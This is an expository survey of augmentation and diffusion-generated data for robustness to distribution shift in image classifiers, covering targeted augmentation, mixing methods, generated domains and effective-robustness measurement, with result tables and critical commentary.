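Gao and colleagues assembled BirdCalls, a set of 4,897 five-second clips from 12 microphones in Hawaii, the Amazon basin and the northeastern United States. Nine microphones are for training and three for testing. The classifier must name one of 31 species or recognize that no bird is calling. It sees each clip as a spectrogram, an image of the sound with time on one axis and pitch on the other. Experts had drawn a box around each call in these images. The augmentation pastes the boxed call onto a birdless recording from the same region, so that the sounds of local insects can still help identify the species. It then varies the image's colours to imitate different microphone settings.

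### Scores on new cameras, hospitals and microphones

The table shows percentage scores on the unseen domains, using macro F1 for iWildCam and BirdCalls and accuracy for Camelyon17. The best generic augmentation was RandAugment on iWildCam and Camelyon17, and a random filter for high or low frequencies on BirdCalls. RandAugment applies randomly chosen image transformations. LISA blends examples of the same class.

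| Training | iWildCam | Camelyon17 | BirdCalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 30.2 | 65.2 | 27.8 |
| Mixup | 28.9 | 69.4 | 26.3 |
| Best generic augmentation | 33.3 | 75.3 | 31.8 |
| LISA | 29.6 | 73.6 | 29.4 |
| CORAL | 30.3 | 62.3 | 27.7 |
| IRM | 27.8 | 62.4 | 28.3 |
| Adversarial (DANN or a variant) | 28.6 | 64.5 | 27.0 |
| Targeted augmentation | 36.5 | 90.5 | 37.8 |

Accuracy on Camelyon17 varies a lot between runs, but here the gain over standard training is 25 points, averaged over 20 runs, with standard errors of 2.6 and 0.9 points for the two methods' averages. The tuning was also reasonably fair, with ten tuning runs for every method. Gao and colleagues selected models on validation cameras and a validation hospital separate from the test domains, but for BirdCalls they selected on the training microphones.

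However, the augmentations relied on annotations that CORAL and IRM do not use. Copy-paste needs an outline of every animal, and the bird augmentation needs a box around every call. BirdCalls is also a less independent test than the other two, because the same people built the dataset and the augmentation. They did check that its performance gap comes from the shift. On part of the test recordings, a model trained on other clips from the test microphones scored 51.9, while one trained on the nine training microphones scored 23.9.

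Gao and colleagues tested the value of preserving robust features by pasting without regard to species or region. Using backgrounds from any training camera lowered the iWildCam score from 36.5 to 34.7, and using recordings from any region lowered the BirdCalls score from 37.8 to 33.7. Preserving the habitat therefore helps, but indiscriminate pasting alone accounts for 4.5 of the 6.3 points gained on iWildCam and 5.9 of the 10 points gained on BirdCalls. To check that the species rule preserves habitat, they also pasted within countries, using approximate camera coordinates, and scored 36.7, almost the same as with the species rule.

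On iWildCam, copy-paste also improved effective robustness, meaning it raised accuracy on new cameras by more than accuracy on the training cameras would predict. Generic augmentations raised it only about as much as predicted.

### What is left to gain after pretraining

The gains are smaller for models with better pretraining. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a large CLIP model, targeted augmentation raised its score from 43.5 to 45.5 on iWildCam and from 96.0 to 97.1 on Camelyon17. Even without the augmentation, CLIP scored higher on both datasets than the smaller networks did with it.

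In *Connect Later*, Qu and Xie (2024) separated the two effects. They used contrastive pretraining, which trains a network without labels to give similar features to two altered versions of the same image.

| Training | iWildCam | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 30.4 | 65.2 |
| Pretraining only | 31.2 | 91.4 |
| Targeted augmentation only | 36.1 | 90.5 |
| Both | 36.9 | 94.9 |

On Camelyon17, pretraining alone did as well as stain jitter, but on iWildCam it barely helped. Qu and Xie attribute this to how the generic alterations used in pretraining connect the domains. For pretraining to transfer, they argue, these alterations should be less likely to change both the species and the camera than to change only one, and iWildCam violates this condition. But they pretrained on unlabelled tissue slides for Camelyon17 and on ImageNet for iWildCam, so the difference could also arise because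 the Camelyon17 pretraining data was closer to the task. Their setting is domain adaptation, which uses unlabelled target data, whereas stain jitter, a simple baseline for generated slides to beat, reached 90.5% without any.

### Mixing examples when the spurious feature is unknown

Mixing needs less knowledge than targeted augmentation. LISA, from Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*, takes two examples with the same label from different domains and averages them:

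x_mix = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ

Here λ is a random number between 0 and 1. The label stays the same, but the blend contains parts of both domains, so the domain predicts the label less well. A second version mixes examples from the same domain but with different labels, and mixes their labels in the same proportion. It helps when domain and label are strongly correlated, but Yao and colleagues used only the first for new domains.

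LISA does not distinguish among the four features. Blending a savanna photograph with a forest photograph weakens the habitat clue along with the trees, and superimposes one animal on the other. This may be why LISA scored slightly below standard training on iWildCam.

LISA did better on Camelyon17. In its designers' own test it reached 77.1%, against 70.3% for standard training. But mixing only patches from the same hospital and class reached 75.5%, and the standard deviation between runs was over six points, so the test cannot show that mixing across hospitals caused the gain. The version of LISA they used did not take hospital labels into account. It mixed any two patches of the same class, which worked best in practice.

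MixStyle, from Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Generalization with MixStyle*, mixes styles instead of images. In the early layers of an image network, the mean m(x) and standard deviation s(x) of each feature channel reflect colour and texture more than content. MixStyle replaces them with a mixture of the values from two images x and x̃:

MixStyle(x) = s_mix · (x − m(x)) / s(x) + m_mix

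where s_mix = λs(x) + (1 − λ)s(x̃), and m_mix is the same mixture of the means. This raised average accuracy on PACS from 79.5% to 83.7%, or to 82.8% without domain labels, whereas ordinary Mixup lowered it to 78.5%. The place matters: when Zhou and colleagues also applied the version without domain labels in the network's last block, which encodes the class, accuracy fell from 82.8% to 75.6%. MixStyle still relies on an assumption about the shift, namely that domains differ in style. That is a safe assumption for photographs and sketches, but less so for two cameras pointing at different trees.

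### Mixing in frequency and pixel space

A 2025 method called Frequency-Pixel Connect tries to get the benefits of targeted augmentation without a separate design for each dataset. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces*, start from the Fourier transform, which writes an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Phase carries most of the outlines, while amplitude mainly carries appearance, such as colour and contrast. To augment an image x₁ with an image x₂ from another domain, the method does the following:

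1. It mixes the amplitudes within a square region of frequencies, A_mix = (1 − λ)A(x₁) + λA(x₂).
2. It combines A_mix with the phase of x₁ and transforms back, which gives an image x_f with the outlines of x₁ and some of the appearance of x₂.
3. It blends the original pixels, x_p = (1 − λ₁)x₁ + λ₁x₂, to restore detail that the frequency step blurs.
4. It returns (1 − λ₂)x_f + λ₂x_p.

The scores below are again for unseen domains. In all four rows, training starts from a pretrained network. Galaxy10 contains images of galaxies from two telescopes, one used for training and the other for testing, and is scored by accuracy.

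| Augmentation in fine-tuning | iWildCam | Camelyon17 | BirdCalls | Galaxy10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 91.4 | 30.1 | 49.5 |
| Pixel mixing | 29.1 | 69.8 | 32.4 | 50.5 |
| Frequency mixing | 34.2 | 95.3 | 35.1 | 58.5 |
| Both | 36.3 | 96.3 | 38.3 | 62.3 |

Most of the gain comes from frequency mixing. Pixel mixing alone lowered the score on Camelyon17 by more than 20 points, probably because it superimposes the cells of two patches, but adding it to frequency mixing improved results on every dataset.

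The results only partly support the paper's claim that the method surpasses augmentations designed for each dataset. On Camelyon17, the method scores 96.3%, above Qu and Xie's 94.9%. On BirdCalls, it leads the targeted augmentation by half a point, less than the targeted augmentation's standard error. On iWildCam, its 36.3 is slightly below both copy-paste (36.5) and copy-paste with pretraining (36.9). Coming this close without animal outlines or knowledge of dyes is still a good result. The Galaxy10 result counts as domain adaptation, though, because the method mixed training images from one telescope with unlabelled test images from the other.

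### What the designer has to know

The main objection to targeted augmentation is that the designer must know the spurious feature before seeing the new domain. Stain jitter, for instance, doesn't prepare a model for a scanner that blurs the image, and designers will add blur to the training set only if they anticipate it.

In many fields, people know a good deal about the shift. Pathologists knew about staining long before Camelyon17 existed. Astronomers can label nearby, bright objects but need to classify distant, faint ones, and they can use physics to predict how an object's light would change with distance. Qu and Xie used this to simulate how labelled objects would look from farther away. On distant objects, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 67.5% with the augmentation alone and to 79.9% with pretraining as well. The augmentation alone also lowered accuracy on nearby objects by almost three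 percentage points.

Partial knowledge can also be enough. A designer who knew that backgrounds mislead the classifier, but knew nothing about habitats, would have used the indiscriminate version of copy-paste, which scored only 1.8 points lower on iWildCam than the habitat-aware version.

When unlabelled target data are available, Qu and Xie suggest finding a feature z on which the training and target domains differ, estimating its distribution in the target, and building a transformation that gives a training example a new value of z drawn from that distribution. Building the transformation still takes expertise, and the method doesn't work for domain generalization.

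Another approach is to let the model find the feature. In *D-GAP*, a successor to Frequency-Pixel Connect from the same group, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compute how strongly the classifier's loss responds to the amplitude at each frequency, and mix in more of the target image where the response is strong. They report beating the best generic method by 2.1 points on iWildCam, 4.2 on Camelyon17, 5.6 on BirdCalls and 9.3 on Galaxy10. But a strong response shows only that the classifier uses a frequency, which may belong to a robust feature or a spurious one. Gao and colleagues wanted the designer to make that distinction.

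*Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), a study of British camera traps, reports that new camera locations remain difficult for wildlife classifiers. Data also shift over time at the same camera. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (Jeon, Tian and colleagues, 2026) followed 546 cameras for at least six months each. Without further training, BioCLIP 2, a large model pretrained on biological images, exceeded 90% accuracy at 161 of them but reached only 50–80% at another 162. Fine-tuning it on a camera's past photographs often made it worse on later ones, partly because the vegetation and the mix of species had changed. Copy-paste can vary the vegetation, but the designer would have to anticipate the change in species separately.

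## Generating new visual domains from one or a few known ones

Some methods try to generate new domains without anyone specifying in advance how they will differ from the known ones. An older approach searches near the training data for images that the current classifier handles badly. More recent methods search among the images a diffusion model can generate. These have raised accuracy on PACS considerably, but much of the gain probably comes from what the diffusion model learned in training.

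### Worst cases near the training data

Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, start from a single source domain with distribution P₀. Instead of the average loss on P₀, they want to minimize the largest average loss on any distribution P within a distance ρ of it:

min over θ of max { E_P[L(θ; x, y)] : D(P, P₀) ≤ ρ }

Here θ stands for the classifier's parameters. D is a Wasserstein distance, the lowest average cost of turning one distribution into the other by moving examples. Moving an example (x, y) to (x′, y′) costs

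c = ½‖g(x) − g(x′)‖² if y = y′, and ∞ otherwise

where g(x) is the vector of features in the network's last hidden layer. Two images can therefore differ in most of their pixels and still be close, if the network represents them similarly.

Searching over all such distributions is intractable, so Volpi and colleagues replace the limit ρ with a penalty of weight γ:

min over θ of max over P { E_P[L(θ; x, y)] − γ · D(P, P₀) }

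The inner maximum now splits into a separate problem for each training example, where we look for the image x that maximizes L(θ; x, yᵢ) − γ · c. A large γ keeps x close to the original. For example, if the loss rises by 2 for each unit that a feature moves, moving it 2 units is optimal when γ is 1, and moving it 0.2 units is optimal when γ is 10.

The training loop alternates between two phases:

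1. Train the classifier on the current dataset for a while (100 steps in the digit experiments).
2. Change the pixels of each image by gradient ascent on the loss minus the penalty (15 steps for digits). Add the changed images to the dataset with their old labels, and return to step 1.

After K rounds, the classifier trains on the whole enlarged dataset. A later round can start from images that an earlier round changed, so small changes can accumulate.

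### Which shifts the neighbourhood contains

Because changing a label has infinite cost, the neighbourhood excludes distributions with new classes or different class frequencies. But this constraint applies only to labels, so if gradient ascent made an image of a 3 look like an 8, it would still be labelled a 3.

Volpi and colleagues mention adding colour to a greyscale image as a shift that their distance should allow. If the features ignored colour, the coloured image would be at distance zero, but its loss would also be unchanged, so training on it would be unnecessary. If the classifier had learned to associate red with hearts, a blue heart would be far from a red one and might lie outside the neighbourhood. The method should therefore help most with changes that affect the features moderately. It is less suited to going from photographs to sketches, because gradient ascent on pixels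 uses no information about what sketches look like. *Learning to Learn Single Domain Generalization* (2020) makes the related objection that the distance constraint keeps the new samples too close to the source.

In the main experiment, Volpi and colleagues trained on 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and tested on four other digit sets. Over ten runs, their method beat standard training on house numbers, synthetic digits and digits with coloured backgrounds. It lowered accuracy on USPS, another set of plain handwritten digits. They attribute the loss to worst-case training sacrificing some accuracy close to the source domain. The right γ depends on the unknown target, but every value they tried beat standard training on the three more distant sets. They also tested the method on simulated driving scenes, where it helped in most cases, and always when the training scenes were at night.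 However, in the digit experiments they compared it only with standard training, two regularization methods and a domain adaptation method, and not with random recolouring, an obvious remedy for coloured backgrounds.

Later methods defined the neighbourhood differently. *AdvST* (2023) builds it from image transformations, which allows larger changes of style but again depends on which transformations the designer includes. *Learning to Generate Novel Domains for Domain Generalization* (2020) trains a generator to make new domains as different as possible from the source domains and from one another, but these new domains may not resemble the target.

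### Mixing known domains with a diffusion model

Feedback-guided Domain Synthesis (FDS) looks for new domains between the known ones. Noori, Cheraghalikhani and colleagues (2025), in *FDS*, proceed as follows:

1. They train one diffusion model on all source domains, with prompts that give the class and the domain, such as "giraffe, sketch".
2. To mix two domains, they encode both prompts for a class and average the codes, c_mix = αc₁ + (1 − α)c₂, with α between 0.3 and 0.7. The diffusion model generates an image from c_mix, which might look partly like a photograph and partly like a sketch. On PACS they make 32,000 images per class.
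3. A classifier trained only on the real images labels the generated ones. They discard every image that it assigns to the wrong class.
4. From the rest, they keep those with the highest entropy, H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ, where pₖ is the probability that the classifier gives to class k. Entropy is high when the classifier is unsure.
5. They train the final classifier on the real images and the selected ones.

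Suppose the prompt asks for a dog. If the classifier gives 98% to dog and 2% to horse, the entropy is 0.10, so the image is unlikely to be selected. If it gives 55% to dog and 45% to horse, the entropy is 0.69 and the image is a good candidate. If those two percentages are swapped, the entropy is the same, but the filter discards the image, even if it correctly shows a dog.

Noori and colleagues tested FDS with a ResNet-50 under DomainBed's protocol. The table gives accuracy in percent on the held-out domains, with the spread over three seeds. The weight averaging method is SWAD, which trains the network in the standard way but averages its weights over many training steps.

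| Training | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, published result | 85.5 ± 0.2 | 77.5 ± 0.4 | 66.5 ± 0.3 |
| Standard, rerun | 84.3 ± 1.1 | 76.2 ± 1.1 | 64.6 ± 1.1 |
| Standard with FDS | 88.8 ± 0.1 | 79.8 ± 0.5 | 71.1 ± 0.1 |
| Weight averaging, rerun | 88.1 ± 0.4 | 78.9 ± 0.5 | 70.3 ± 0.4 |
| Weight averaging with FDS | 90.5 ± 0.3 | 79.7 ± 0.5 | 73.5 ± 0.4 |

The paper reports gains of 4.5, 3.6 and 6.5 points over its own rerun of standard training. Over the published results for standard training, the gains are 3.3, 2.3 and 4.6 points. On PACS and Office-Home, the gains are well above the spread across seeds with either baseline. On VLCS with weight averaging, the gain is only 0.8 points, too small to distinguish from chance with three seeds. VLCS consists entirely of photographs, so mixing its domains may help less. On PACS and VLCS, FDS is also hard to distinguish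 from CDGA, an earlier diffusion method that reached 88.5 ± 0.5 and 79.6 ± 0.3, but it leads CDGA by 2.9 points on Office-Home.

The ablation on PACS separates generation from mixing and filtering.

| Added to the real images | Standard | Weight averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.30 | 88.11 |
| Augmented copies of real images | 84.55 | 88.02 |
| Generated images, unmixed | 86.03 | 89.01 |
| Mixed images, selected at random | not given | 89.65 |
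| Mixed images, filtered | 88.77 | 90.50 |

Adding augmented copies barely changed the results, so the gain does not come from the number of images alone. With weight averaging, generation added 0.90 points, mixing 0.64 and filtering 0.85. These averages have a spread of 0.3 to 0.4 points across seeds, so the total gain is reliable but the size of each contribution is uncertain.

Noori and colleagues also made some choices using the test domains. They tested two ways of mixing on the held-out PACS domains and adopted the more accurate one, which led by 0.85 points. They also varied the number of selected images on PACS, and accuracy ranged from 89.6% to 90.5%. The PACS result is therefore probably a little too high. Part of the gain is also unrelated to distribution shift, since FDS raised accuracy on the training domains by 0.9 points with standard training.

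### Searching a generator from a single source domain

Methods that mix source domains can't be used when there is only one. In *PAPT++*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) return to the worst-case objective but search the output of Stable Diffusion v1.5 instead of changing pixels.

1. They prompt the generator with "a photo of a [class]" and fine-tune a small set of added weights. One term in the objective rewards images that fit the prompt, according to a model of human preferences. Another penalizes similarity between images of the same class. The generator then makes 32 reference images per class.
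2. They train a classifier on the source domain.
3. They freeze the classifier and adjust the generator for ten steps to minimize L_den − λ · L_risk. L_risk is the classifier's average loss on newly generated images. L_den is the usual diffusion training loss, computed on the reference images, and it keeps the generator from drifting away from the class.
4. The generator makes 16 images per class, and the classifier trains on these and the source images.
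5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 for eight rounds, which comes to 896 generated images on PACS.

L_den serves the same purpose as the distance penalty in Volpi and colleagues' method, but it measures closeness to generated reference images rather than to the source. The source images affect the generator only through the classifier's loss.

Xu and colleagues also prove a bound. Averaged over classes, it has the form

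target risk ≤ worst-case risk in the search set + L_max · ρ

where L_max is the largest possible loss and ρ, which now has a different meaning, is the total variation distance between the target and the nearest distribution in the search set. It lies between 0 and 1. If the search set misses the target entirely, ρ is 1 and the bound holds for any classifier, however bad. Without target data nobody can estimate ρ, so the bound doesn't show that the method will work on a given target.

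The next table gives average accuracy in percent with a ResNet-18. Each domain serves once as the only source, and the other three are targets.

| Training | PACS | VLCS |
|---|---|---|
| Source domain only | 46.60 | 61.95 |
| With reference images | 67.49 | 71.42 |
| With eight rounds of generation, no classifier feedback (λ = 0) | 72.67 | 72.25 |
| Full method | 73.43 | 74.21 |

The method gains 26.8 points on PACS, and 26.1 of those remain without feedback from the classifier. Its main new idea, using that feedback to search for hard images, adds 0.8 points on PACS and 2.0 on VLCS. The feedback barely made the images harder for the classifier that guided the search (its average loss was 0.79 with feedback and 0.78 without), but it did make them harder for a second classifier.

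Xu and colleagues ran three seeds but give only the means for PACS, VLCS and Office-Home. They give the spread for CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs with added blur, noise and other corruptions. On that set, the method averaged 82.3%, against 68.9% for standard training, with a spread of 1.9 to 3.1 points depending on the severity. If the spread on PACS is similar, the 0.8-point gain from classifier feedback and the 0.7-point lead over PAPT, the group's previous method, could easily be due to chance.

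The settings affect accuracy even more. Increasing λ 250-fold raised accuracy on PACS from 73.4% to 75.3% but lowered it on VLCS from 74.2% to 71.3%. Xu and colleagues say they did not use target data to select models, and their main PACS result is indeed not the highest they found. But because changing one setting can shift accuracy by about two or three points, a lead of one or two points is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

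### Hard images and wrong labels

A classifier can have a high loss on a generated image of a dog because the dog is unusual or because the image no longer looks like a dog. The loss does not distinguish these cases, but the first may teach the classifier something, while the second adds a wrong label to the training data.

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Risky Samples with Conformity Constraints via Diffusion Models*, study this problem directly. Their method, RiskyDiff, steers each denoising step towards a higher value of

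S = L(f(x̂), y) + λ · h(x̂) · t_y

where x̂ is the current estimate of the finished image, h(x̂) its CLIP embedding and t_y the CLIP embedding of the class name. The first term favours images that the classifier f gets wrong, and the second favours images that CLIP matches to the class. The generator also receives an image embedding typical of the class, as a further constraint.

Yu and colleagues varied the strength of the steering on NICO++, a set of photographs of objects in different surroundings. The classifier got 8.6% of the generated images wrong at strength 1, 40.2% at 10 and 73.8% at 50. But above 20, many more images no longer showed their class, such as strange-looking aeroplanes. At strength 10, raising λ, the weight on the CLIP term, from zero to its largest value lowered the error rate from 41.3% to 15.9%. A high error rate on generated images is therefore a poor measure of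 how useful they are.

Retraining on the generated images is a better test. For PACS, Yu and colleagues trained four networks on art paintings and tested them on the other three domains. Plain generation uses the same diffusion model without steering. AdvDiff, an earlier method, steers generation towards errors and relies only on the class label to preserve the class.

| Added images | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-B2 | ViT-B/16 |
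|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6 | 77.7 | 76.3 | 72.3 |
| Plain generation | 73.6 ± 1.8 | 74.4 ± 1.1 | 78.3 ± 0.7 | 73.6 ± 2.8 |
| AdvDiff | 70.8 ± 0.4 | 74.4 ± 0.7 | 78.3 ± 1.0 | 75.0 ± 0.4 |
| RiskyDiff | 77.8 ± 0.8 | 81.4 ± 1.0 | 82.8 ± 0.5 | 79.1 ± 0.1 |

RiskyDiff beat plain generation by 4.2 to 7.0 points, more than the spread over three seeds. It also led on NICO++ with all four networks, by 1.5 to 3.1 points. This is better evidence that selecting hard images helps than the PAPT++ ablation. Yu and colleagues attribute the accuracy losses from AdvDiff to wrong labels. That could explain the DenseNet result, but on the ResNet-50, plain generation lowered accuracy just as much without steering towards errors. The networks trained without added images have no reported spread, so 77.7% may also have been a lucky run.

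Xu and colleagues measured the problem by asking how often CLIP assigned a generated image to its intended class.

| Variant of PAPT++ | CLIP agrees with the label | Accuracy on PACS |
|---|---|---|
| No classifier feedback | 93.1% | 72.67% |
| Full method | 87.5% | 73.43% |
| Feedback without L_den | 61.8% | 70.65% |

Removing L_den produced the images that were hardest for both classifiers, but accuracy fell. The full method produces harder images, but with somewhat more doubtful labels. CLIP is an imperfect check, however, because it can also misclassify an unusual but correct image.

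Noori and colleagues use a more cautious filter, which rejects any image that the source-trained classifier misclassifies. This removes many bad labels, but also good images that could have corrected the classifier's mistakes. Compared with selection by entropy alone, rejecting misclassified images made no difference on PACS but added 0.4 points on VLCS and 1.5 on Office-Home. Office-Home has 65 classes, so a generated image may be more likely to resemble a class other than its label.

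### Where the new styles come from

Stable Diffusion was trained on a huge collection of captioned images, so it had probably seen photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of all seven PACS classes. The FDS and PAPT++ papers don't report a test of how much this contributed. The PAPT++ results for each source domain give some indication. The table compares them with results for UDIM, which changes how the network is optimized and uses no diffusion model. Both methods use a ResNet-18.

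| Source domain | Source only | UDIM | PAPT++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art paintings | 58.6 | 80.5 | 70.0 |
| Cartoons | 66.4 | 80.3 | 80.5 |
| Photographs | 34.0 | 60.9 | 61.1 |
| Sketches | 27.5 | 65.6 | 82.2 |
| Average | 46.6 | 71.8 | 73.4 |

PAPT++ leads on average only because of its result with sketches as the source. In that case, photographs are one of the three targets and the generator's prompt is "a photo of a dog", so the classifier trains on images that closely resemble a supposedly unseen domain. With photographs as the source, the same prompt adds less that is new, and PAPT++ does about as well as UDIM. But the prompt can't be the whole explanation, because with a ResNet-50, PAPT++ leads by 5.7 points when photographs are the source, as well as by 17.7 when sketches are. Accuracies for each target would help to show how much the prompt matters, but Xu and colleagues give only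 averages over the three.

FDS is a less clear case, because its generator was trained on the source domains and its prompts name only those. But Xu and colleagues also list that generator as Stable Diffusion v1.5, so it had seen other styles before this training. With standard training, FDS produced its largest gain on sketches, where accuracy rose from 74.5% to 83.0%. Adding unmixed images from the source domains already raised accuracy on sketches to 80.3%, with a spread of 2.3 points. Those images may have helped by showing more varied shapes, or the generator may have carried over something it learned from sketches in pretraining, which would be a form of leakage.

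Even when a generator can produce images of the target condition, training on them may not help. *Let Synthetic Data Shine* (2025) reports that adding generated scenes with fog and rain to a training set of clear daylight street scenes did not significantly improve an object detector's performance on real target domains, and in some cases made it worse. The generated images looked realistic and varied, but in the detector's feature space they clustered too tightly to represent the real conditions.

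## Adding Stable Diffusion images to ImageNet

PACS has about 10,000 images, so a generator can easily supply more than that. Bansal and Grover tested whether generated images still help when the training set is ImageNet, which has 1.3 million real photographs. Adding an equal number of Stable Diffusion images raised accuracy on sketches and renditions by about 15 points without lowering it on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Photographs from other sources showed little or no gain. Many of the captions used to generate the images specified sketches and renditions, which explains much of this difference.

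### 1.3 million images from 80 captions

Bansal and Grover used Stable Diffusion v1.5 without adapting it to ImageNet. They built the captions from 80 templates that CLIP's developers had published for testing CLIP. Generating the images took about ten days on five graphics cards.

They then trained five networks from scratch with three random seeds each: ResNet-18, ResNeXt-50, ResNeXt-101, EfficientNet-B0 and MobileNet-V2. They trained each network on the real images, the generated images, or both. The table gives the accuracy of ResNeXt-50 in percent. For the rows marked "fine-tuned", they first trained the generator for one pass over all of ImageNet.

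| Training images | ImageNet | Sketch | R | V2 | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 78.4 | 25.0 | 42.2 | 68.5 | 40.6 |
| Generated | 32.4 | 21.6 | 37.4 | 26.2 | 19.4 |
| Generated, fine-tuned | 38.1 | 9.4 | 18.4 | 28.0 | 16.7 |
| Real and generated | 78.4 | 40.1 | 56.2 | 66.5 | 39.4 |
| Real and generated, fine-tuned | 78.0 | 28.2 | 41.5 | 66.0 | 37.5 |

Generated images alone are a poor substitute for real ones. Training only on them gave about 30% accuracy on ImageNet across the five networks. Wrong labels may be one reason. Twenty people judged that real images showed the intended class 96% of the time and generated images 86% of the time, although they saw only ten images of each kind. The generated images of a class were also more similar to one another than the real ones were, as measured by CLIP.

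Adding the generated images to the real ones raised ResNeXt-50's accuracy by 15.1 points on Sketch and 14.0 on R, but lowered it by 2.0 on V2 and 1.2 on ObjectNet. Averaged over all five networks, accuracy hardly changed on V2 and rose by about one point on ObjectNet. The standard deviation between seeds was 0.2 to 1 point, so the gains on Sketch and R are clearly real, but the average gain on ObjectNet is uncertain.

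The mixture has twice as many images as ImageNet, which could improve accuracy by itself. To control for this, Bansal and Grover also held the total at 1.3 million and replaced real images with generated ones. Average accuracy on the four shifted sets still rose at first, but it fell by 15 points when the generated share went from 75% to 100%, so some real images are necessary.

### Measuring effective robustness

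Because accuracy on shifted images usually rises with accuracy on ImageNet, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, defined the effective robustness of a classifier f as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the original test set and acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one. The function β gives the acc₂ expected of an ordinary classifier with the same acc₁. Taori and colleagues fitted β to 78 models trained on ImageNet without any method meant to improve robustness.

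If ResNeXt-50 trained on real images lies exactly on the fitted line for Sketch, then β(78.4) = 25.0. The network trained on the mixture also scores 78.4% on ImageNet but 40.1% on Sketch, so its effective robustness would be 40.1 − 25.0 = 15.1 points. If it had scored 80% on ImageNet, and the line predicted 27% on Sketch at that level, its effective robustness would be only 13.1 points.

The next table gives Bansal and Grover's effective robustness results, averaged over the five networks. The last column is a rough estimate of β, calculated by subtracting the effective robustness of generated data alone from the accuracy of ResNeXt-50 trained on it.

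| Test set | Effective robustness, real and generated | Effective robustness, generated alone | Accuracy, generated alone | Implied β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketch | 14.9 | 37.8 | 21.6 | −16.2 |
| R | 16.7 | 45.3 | 37.4 | −7.9 |
| V2 | 0.5 | 9.1 | 26.2 | 17.1 |
| ObjectNet | 2.3 | 49.9 | 19.4 | −30.5 |

An accuracy of −30.5% is impossible. The figure is approximate because it combines an average over five networks with the accuracy of one, but it is clearly negative. β could be positive on ObjectNet only if the networks trained on generated images averaged above 49.9% accuracy there, and ResNeXt-50 gets only 40.6% even with real images. β is also negative on ImageNet-C, which consists of ImageNet test photographs with added noise, blur and other damage. Generated data alone gave an accuracy of 3.3% and an effective robustness of 25.5 points, which implies a β of −22.2%.

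The cause is that a straight line is extended below the range where it fits well. Ordinary ImageNet classifiers mostly score between 55% and 85%, and a straight line fits well in that range. For ObjectNet, a line through 40.6% at an ImageNet accuracy of 78.4% and −30.5% at 32.4% falls by about 1.5 points for each point of ImageNet accuracy lost, reaching zero at an ImageNet accuracy of about 52%. Below that, a classifier that got every ObjectNet image wrong would still have positive effective robustness, and lower ImageNet accuracy would make it appear more robust.

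### A baseline that stays above zero

Taori and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting the line to transformed accuracies, using logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). Converting the result back always gives a value between 0 and 1. Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, refitted this line for the average of five shifted test sets, namely the four above and ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified:

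β(z) = logit⁻¹(0.76 · logit(z) − 1.49)

For the ResNeXt-50 trained on generated images, z is 0.324 and its logit is −0.74, so the formula gives an expected average of logit⁻¹(−2.05), or 11.4%. Even if the network got every image in ImageNet-A wrong, its average over the five sets would be 20.9%, so its effective robustness is at least 9.5 points, and probably not much higher because ImageNet-A is so hard. Bansal and Grover's average for generated data alone, over their four sets, was 35.6 points.

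The logit line was also fitted mostly to accurate models, but some evidence supports it at low accuracies. Crabbé and colleagues tested three CLIP models trained only on captioned ImageNet photographs, which scored 25–28% on ImageNet and 9–10% on the shifted sets, as the formula predicts. A CLIP model trained on 15 million captioned photographs from elsewhere scored 32% on ImageNet and 18% on the shifted sets, much like the network trained on generated images. Training on generated images alone therefore seems to bring some effective robustness, but no more than one might expect from training on a different, more varied collection.

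Even with a better curve, the measure depends on the choice of original test set. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) compares models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of web photographs, and reaches contradictory conclusions depending on which collection supplies that test set. It proposes controlling for accuracy on both test sets. The same problem arises for a network trained only on generated images. ImageNet is itself a shifted test set for such a network, so a small gap between its accuracy on ImageNet and on Sketch does not show that it is robust to shift.

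Taori and colleagues also said that a useful method must have positive relative robustness, meaning that it raises a model's accuracy on the shifted set. Training on generated data alone fails this requirement on all four sets. On ObjectNet, for example, it lowers ResNeXt-50's accuracy by 21.2 points. The results for the mixture are more reliable, because its ImageNet accuracy is within the range of ordinary classifiers.

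### Templates that name the test domain

The 80 templates include prompts for several kinds of rendition found in ImageNet-R, such as origami and tattoos. Thirty-four describe something other than an ordinary photograph, including six that describe a sketch, a drawing or a doodle. If Bansal and Grover used all templates equally often, each class gained about 100 such drawings, twice the 50 test images per class in ImageNet-Sketch.

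They recognized this themselves and measured how close the training images were to each test set using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the means and covariances of two sets of images in the feature space of a pretrained network. The generated images were closer than the real ones to Sketch (210 against 248) and R (190 against 225), but farther from V2 (223 against 179) and ObjectNet (255 against 224). The large gains were on Sketch and R, the two sets that the generated images were closer to.

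Bansal and Grover also varied the templates, using 100 ImageNet classes, 130,000 real images and 130,000 generated ones. The table gives percent accuracy, averaged over ResNet-18, ResNeXt-50 and ResNeXt-101.

| Added images | ImageNet | Sketch | R | V2 | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7 | 28.6 | 49.8 | 74.8 | 42.3 |
| "a photo of a [class]" | 87.4 | 35.7 | 59.5 | 75.6 | 44.9 |
| "a rendition of a [class]" | 87.4 | 46.3 | 67.8 | 76.0 | 46.5 |
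| All 80 templates | 86.8 | 48.4 | 71.2 | 76.0 | 47.5 |

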